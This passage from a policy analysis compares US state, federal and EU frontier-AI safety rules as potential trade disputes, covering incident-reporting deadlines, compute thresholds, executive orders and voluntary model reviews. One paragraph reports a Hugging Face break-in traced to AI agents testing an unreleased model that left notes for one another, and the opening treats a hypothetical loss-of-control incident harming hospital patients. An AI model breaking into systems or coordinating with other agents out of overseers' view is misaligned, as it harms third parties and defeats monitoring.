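| New York | Loss of control causing injury | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday, March 6 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| California | Loss of control causing injury | Tuesday, March 16 | $1 million |

If patients were still in imminent danger, both states would also require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the damage to the hospital's systems counted as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the EU's deadline would move up to Wednesday. The EU's code would also require follow-up reports, while the states merely allow a developer to amend its first one.

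USTR would have trouble presenting the EU's reporting deadlines as harsh, since New York's is shorter than most of them. It would have a better argument about scope, because the EU wants reports on break-ins that hurt nobody and the states generally don't.

### Do the thresholds still catch the leading models?

If the developer in this example had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it would not have had to report the incident to California or New York. This matters more than legislators probably expected, because Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

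The states' counting method does not close the gap. Both laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers. But Anthropic's figure also includes that later training, according to a LessWrong forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Anthropic is still probably a large frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guessed that its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold, and one such model is enough. But the main duties apply to individual frontier models. Anthropic's framework legally has to cover only the models above the threshold, and California encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving the others. Anthropic publishes safety reports on smaller models too, so the gap matters most for a company that would publish only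 what the law requires.

The threshold can also produce odd results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so the model falls outside both state laws. A few months later, the developer spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on an update that makes the model slightly better at accounting. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model now counts as a frontier model under both laws.

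The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover both versions. In late November, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected to a proposed American safety threshold at that level. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ he associated with leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). His concern about small companies is reasonable, but Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens his comparison. If some leading models used less than 10²⁶ operations, they are less than ten times above the proposed threshold. Raising it to spare small developers could exempt some of the best models in the world.

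Older forecasts assumed that training computation would rise with capability. A legal note on Mondaq cited a projection of around 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection may still prove right, but a count based on that threshold would miss some models that legislators meant to cover.

California has a way to correct this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can check. It accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

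One alternative is to measure the model instead of the computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains models to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss alone could therefore miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

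The EU regulates some leading American models that the states don't. This matters in a trade dispute because the EU can't claim to be applying an American rule when it regulates a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, as a foreign government that had copied California's threshold could.

### The executive order of December 2025

The federal government tried to override state AI laws before New York had even signed its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to a defense bill failed later that year. On December 11 Trump turned to an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He gave several agencies a part in it:

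- The Justice Department was to set up a task force within 30 days with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States with laws on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband program. Other agencies could make grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
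- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. He exempted child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases and use of AI, and left room for other exemptions. He did not list frontier safety duties. The exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so the task force could in principle still sue over a child safety law.

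The only state law Trump named in the final order was Colorado's, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. He argued that it might force models to give false results. A draft that leaked in November had also criticized California's new disclosure law, clearly SB 53, as burdensome and based on speculation about catastrophe, so somebody in the administration evidently wanted to target that law too.

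Parts of the order still fit SB 53 better than Colorado's law. Commerce had to list laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans. The FCC's proposed standard would also address the same subject as SB 53.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. California wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states can also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, although developers would still have to send New York a copy.

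### Which laws Washington has gone after

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law that Trump had named. The case was about discrimination in AI decisions, not catastrophic risks.

xAI had also sued California in December 2025, over a different law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It could have challenged SB 53 as well, but it chose the law about data. This matches its decision in Europe, where it signed the code's safety chapter and rejected the copyright rules.

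The Commerce Department missed the March deadline for its list of onerous state laws. If the list names SB 53 or the RAISE Act, that would be the closest domestic equivalent to an entry in the NTE report. The order has not visibly slowed either state. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order came out, and California was planning stricter rules eleven months later.

The clearest federal objection to a state frontier safety law came in Utah. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It called the bill unfixable, and the bill did not pass. HB 286's duties were much like California's, and the president's own party controls Utah, so the White House's silence in court about SB 53 looks more like caution than approval. Suing California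 would take a lot of effort and achieve little, because the largest developers can easily live with the law, and the government might lose.

### The March 2026 framework and the bills in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had asked for. It recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It also argued that states should not regulate AI development, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud, and could still decide how their own agencies use AI.

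The framework is a greater threat to SB 53 than the order was. Colorado's law mostly concerned the use of AI to make decisions about people, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate the companies that develop the models. A ban on state regulation of AI development would affect those two laws most directly, even though the framework did not single them out.

Congress has since considered replacing the state duties with federal ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according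 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would also override state AI laws, but would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. California has no power to block them.

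Congress does not appear to have passed either bill by early December, but the bills still show that supporting preemption does not require opposing safety duties. A senator can want California to stop regulating AI developers so that the federal government can regulate them instead, perhaps more strictly. If the Senate draft became law, US officials could hardly call the European Commission's power to take a model off the market unfair.

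### Do state laws undercut a trade complaint?

SB 53 falls mainly on American companies, but nobody thinks California wrote it to harm them. This is the best argument that state AI laws weaken US claims of discrimination against similar foreign laws. If a foreign law used the same thresholds, USTR would need better evidence of bias than a list of affected companies.

The state laws also make the burden of foreign AI safety rules look small, because a company that has written a framework for California can reuse much of it in South Korea or the EU. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. USTR would have to identify what a foreign requirement adds.

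The US government's reply is that California doesn't make US trade policy. The White House has opposed state regulation of AI development and asked the EU to pause the AI Act, so it can claim to be consistent. The government has also disregarded state policy in a trade dispute before. In February 2021, Maryland enacted a tax on digital advertising, with rates of up to 10% and a threshold based on worldwide revenue. Four months later, USTR still approved tariffs on six countries over similar digital taxes.

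But if the administration objects to safety duties even when California imposes them on Californian companies, its complaint is about the burden rather than discrimination by nationality. That complaint could still support a Section 301 case against an "unreasonable" practice, though the case would be harder to make in public while members of both parties in Congress were drafting similar duties. It would also do little for the United States under most of the reciprocal trade agreements, whose promises on digital services are mainly about discrimination.

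Maryland's digital tax is also an imperfect precedent. Only one state had such a tax, and large companies fought it in court. By contrast, at least two of the largest states impose safety duties on frontier AI developers, and most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code, including its safety chapter. USTR would get much less help from industry in attacking duties that companies have mostly accepted.

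The comparison with state law protects some foreign requirements better than others. A country that copied SB 53 would have a good defense against a charge of discrimination and a decent one against a charge of unreasonableness. The EU could use the same defense for its requirements on safety frameworks and incident reports. It would not help with compulsory outside evaluation or the copyright policy, which have no counterpart in either state law. Both were among the subjects the US Mission raised in its April 2025 protest.

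## Federal review of frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the US government set up a process to review some of the most capable AI models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the White House has not published the rules. There is no public sign that the reviews have softened or hardened the government's statements on foreign AI safety laws. President Trump's statements on AI risk shifted several times that autumn, but no published account reports him naming a foreign safety law or threatening tariffs over one.

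### From a canceled ceremony to a signed order

The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot* traces the government's new interest in oversight partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model with superior hacking skills. A model that finds unknown software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them first, so officials had reason to want early access. The Commerce Department had already signed agreements with leading developers to test models before release.

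In May, Trump was due to sign an order extending this arrangement, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry worries that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China catch up. But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

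Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The main change was that the government's early access shrank from 90 days to 30, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the process works like this:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
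2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to some banks on October 1 and to everyone else on October 15, officials could have it from September 1, about six weeks before the public.

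Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House declined to release it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

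Most of what outsiders know about the federal review framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. One of her sources said it defines neither condition clearly. Developers were reportedly told to submit nearly finished models, which officials would test in secure facilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be excluded, so the reviews would miss the Chinese releases that worry US officials most.

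At least one large developer, OpenAI, has used the process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed its Astra model. He noted that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *EU tech chief*.

The secrecy would be awkward in a trade dispute. Most of the reciprocal trade agreements require partners to publish draft regulations and consult foreign companies about them. If Indonesia reviewed American models under unpublished criteria, USTR would have good reason to complain. Washington can answer that a voluntary framework is not a regulation, but that argument holds only if developers are really free to refuse.

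### When the government did not ask

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers against Anthropic. It told the company that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

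The department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the government had also asked OpenAI four days earlier to stagger a release; it issued no formal order, but the commerce secretary called with a warning. After that, a developer might reasonably doubt that it could refuse a voluntary review without consequences.

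The US government kept two leading American models from European customers for up to 18 days. The European Commission can take a model off the EU market under the AI Act but has not yet done so. US officials could still distinguish the two powers, because export controls rest on national security, for which trade agreements usually make exceptions, but they would have more trouble arguing that no responsible government should be able to withdraw a model.

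Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order continues Trump's preference for broad executive discretion rather than ordinary rules. That seems right, and it matters to companies as well as to foreign governments. A developer can learn what California requires by reading SB 53, but it has no similar way to predict a call from the commerce secretary.

### Reviews, promises and legal duties

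On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all.

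The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The table compares the accord and the June order with the safety laws in California and the EU.

| | Federal review | White House accord | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes, officially | Yes | No | No, though it can decline to sign the code |
| Models covered | Chosen by the NSA on classified criteria | Frontier models | Above a compute threshold | Above a lower compute threshold |
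| Main risks | Cyber operations | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
| Who checks | Government officials | The company and an outside auditor | The company | The company and outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Duty to report incidents | No | None known | Yes | Yes |
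| Penalties | None | None | Fines | Much larger fines |

The federal review is more intrusive than California's law in one way, because officials can test the model themselves instead of reading the company's summary. But it happens once, shortly before release. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another (Nolan). Inspecting a nearly finished model would be too late to prevent a similar break-in. Rules on monitoring and incident reporting are better suited to such cases, although SB 53's definition of an incident would not have covered this one.

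The accord is also hard to reconcile with the protest of April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU objected to outside testing in the draft code of practice. Seventeen months later, Trump endorsed outside evaluation. The accord's auditor would assess whether a company's controls work, while the EU's code requires an outside assessment of a model's risks, and a signatory of the code answers to a regulator that can fine it. Still, US officials can no longer easily argue that outside evaluation is unreasonable in principle, and they have a better argument against compulsion.

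Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign any part of the EU's code, which suggests that some companies see the same difference. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed but called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

### The exchange at Chapel Hill

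The disagreement with Europe came up in public in early September, at the G20 innovation summit where Kratsios, the White House science adviser, launched his "Carolina Principles". When he asked business leaders there what foreign governments should and should not do, Elon Musk replied that new things must be "default legal as opposed to default illegal", and said that in the EU they are generally illegal by default.

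This is a poor description of the AI Act's safety duties. A developer of a general-purpose model does not need the Commission's permission before release, though it must assess the risks and may face an order afterward. Musk's company, xAI, had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code.

Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Axios the contrast was not "so like black and white". She said the EU was drafting its own plan to test models before deployment and give trusted partners early access, and was discussing the subject with G7 countries. The EU and the US may therefore end up with similar reviews, though Washington could still object if the EU made its version compulsory.

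The exchange was harsher than the American position on the AI Act had been since the 2025 protest, but it added little substance. Musk spoke as an executive, and Kratsios invited criticism of foreign rules but did not ask the EU to repeal anything.

### Trump's statements, September to November

Read in order, Trump's remarks do not move steadily in either direction.

- September 14: He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (2026).
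- September 29: He signed the accord with the six companies and praised their "self-policing".
- Early October: He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).
- October 4: He announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner (2026) reported.
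- Early November: He told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the US far behind China. This comes from Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
- November 19: He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed strict regulation.

News organizations disagree about what Trump said on November 19. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation".

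The difference matters for foreign laws. "Robust regulation" would cover the EU AI Act, as well as SB 53 and the bills in Congress. "Globalist regulation" sounds more like an international treaty or regulator, and might not cover a law that one government passes for its own market. Euronews interpreted the remarks as a rejection of global rules in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), which fits the setting, since Xi was calling for cooperation on AI safety at the same meeting.

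In both versions, Trump goes on to promise not to let such regulation happen. That could be a threat, but he named no country, law or penalty. IANS notes that the circulated excerpts did not identify a specific rule to be withdrawn. The remark does not reach level 4 on the six-level scale.

After talks with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump also said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included it.

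These talks show that Trump will consider at least some limits on AI when he negotiates them himself with a rival power. They are weak evidence of how he views laws that bind American companies abroad, because a promise about military decisions doesn't require anything of a model developer selling in Europe.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Pressure for mandatory rules also came from the companies that such rules would bind. Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a federal law that would require:

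- risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators working inside the leading companies
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one

The government could also block risky training. He opposed a general pause.

The plan would be stricter than SB 53 and, in some respects, than the EU AI Act, which does not make developers wait before using a new model in their own research. A US trade official who attacked other countries' mandatory risk assessments would have to explain why the head of a leading American developer was asking for them in the United States.

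Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The standard trade complaint is nearly the opposite, that foreign governments use regulation to hurt large American companies. Both could be true of different laws. But an administration that made both arguments about the same safety duties would be claiming that they help Anthropic and Google when the US imposes them and harm the same companies when the EU does.

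The plan did not lead to a new position on foreign laws either. Sacks was arguing about American legislation, and no account of his reply mentions Europe or South Korea. That autumn, the government's public demands on the EU were still about the DMA.
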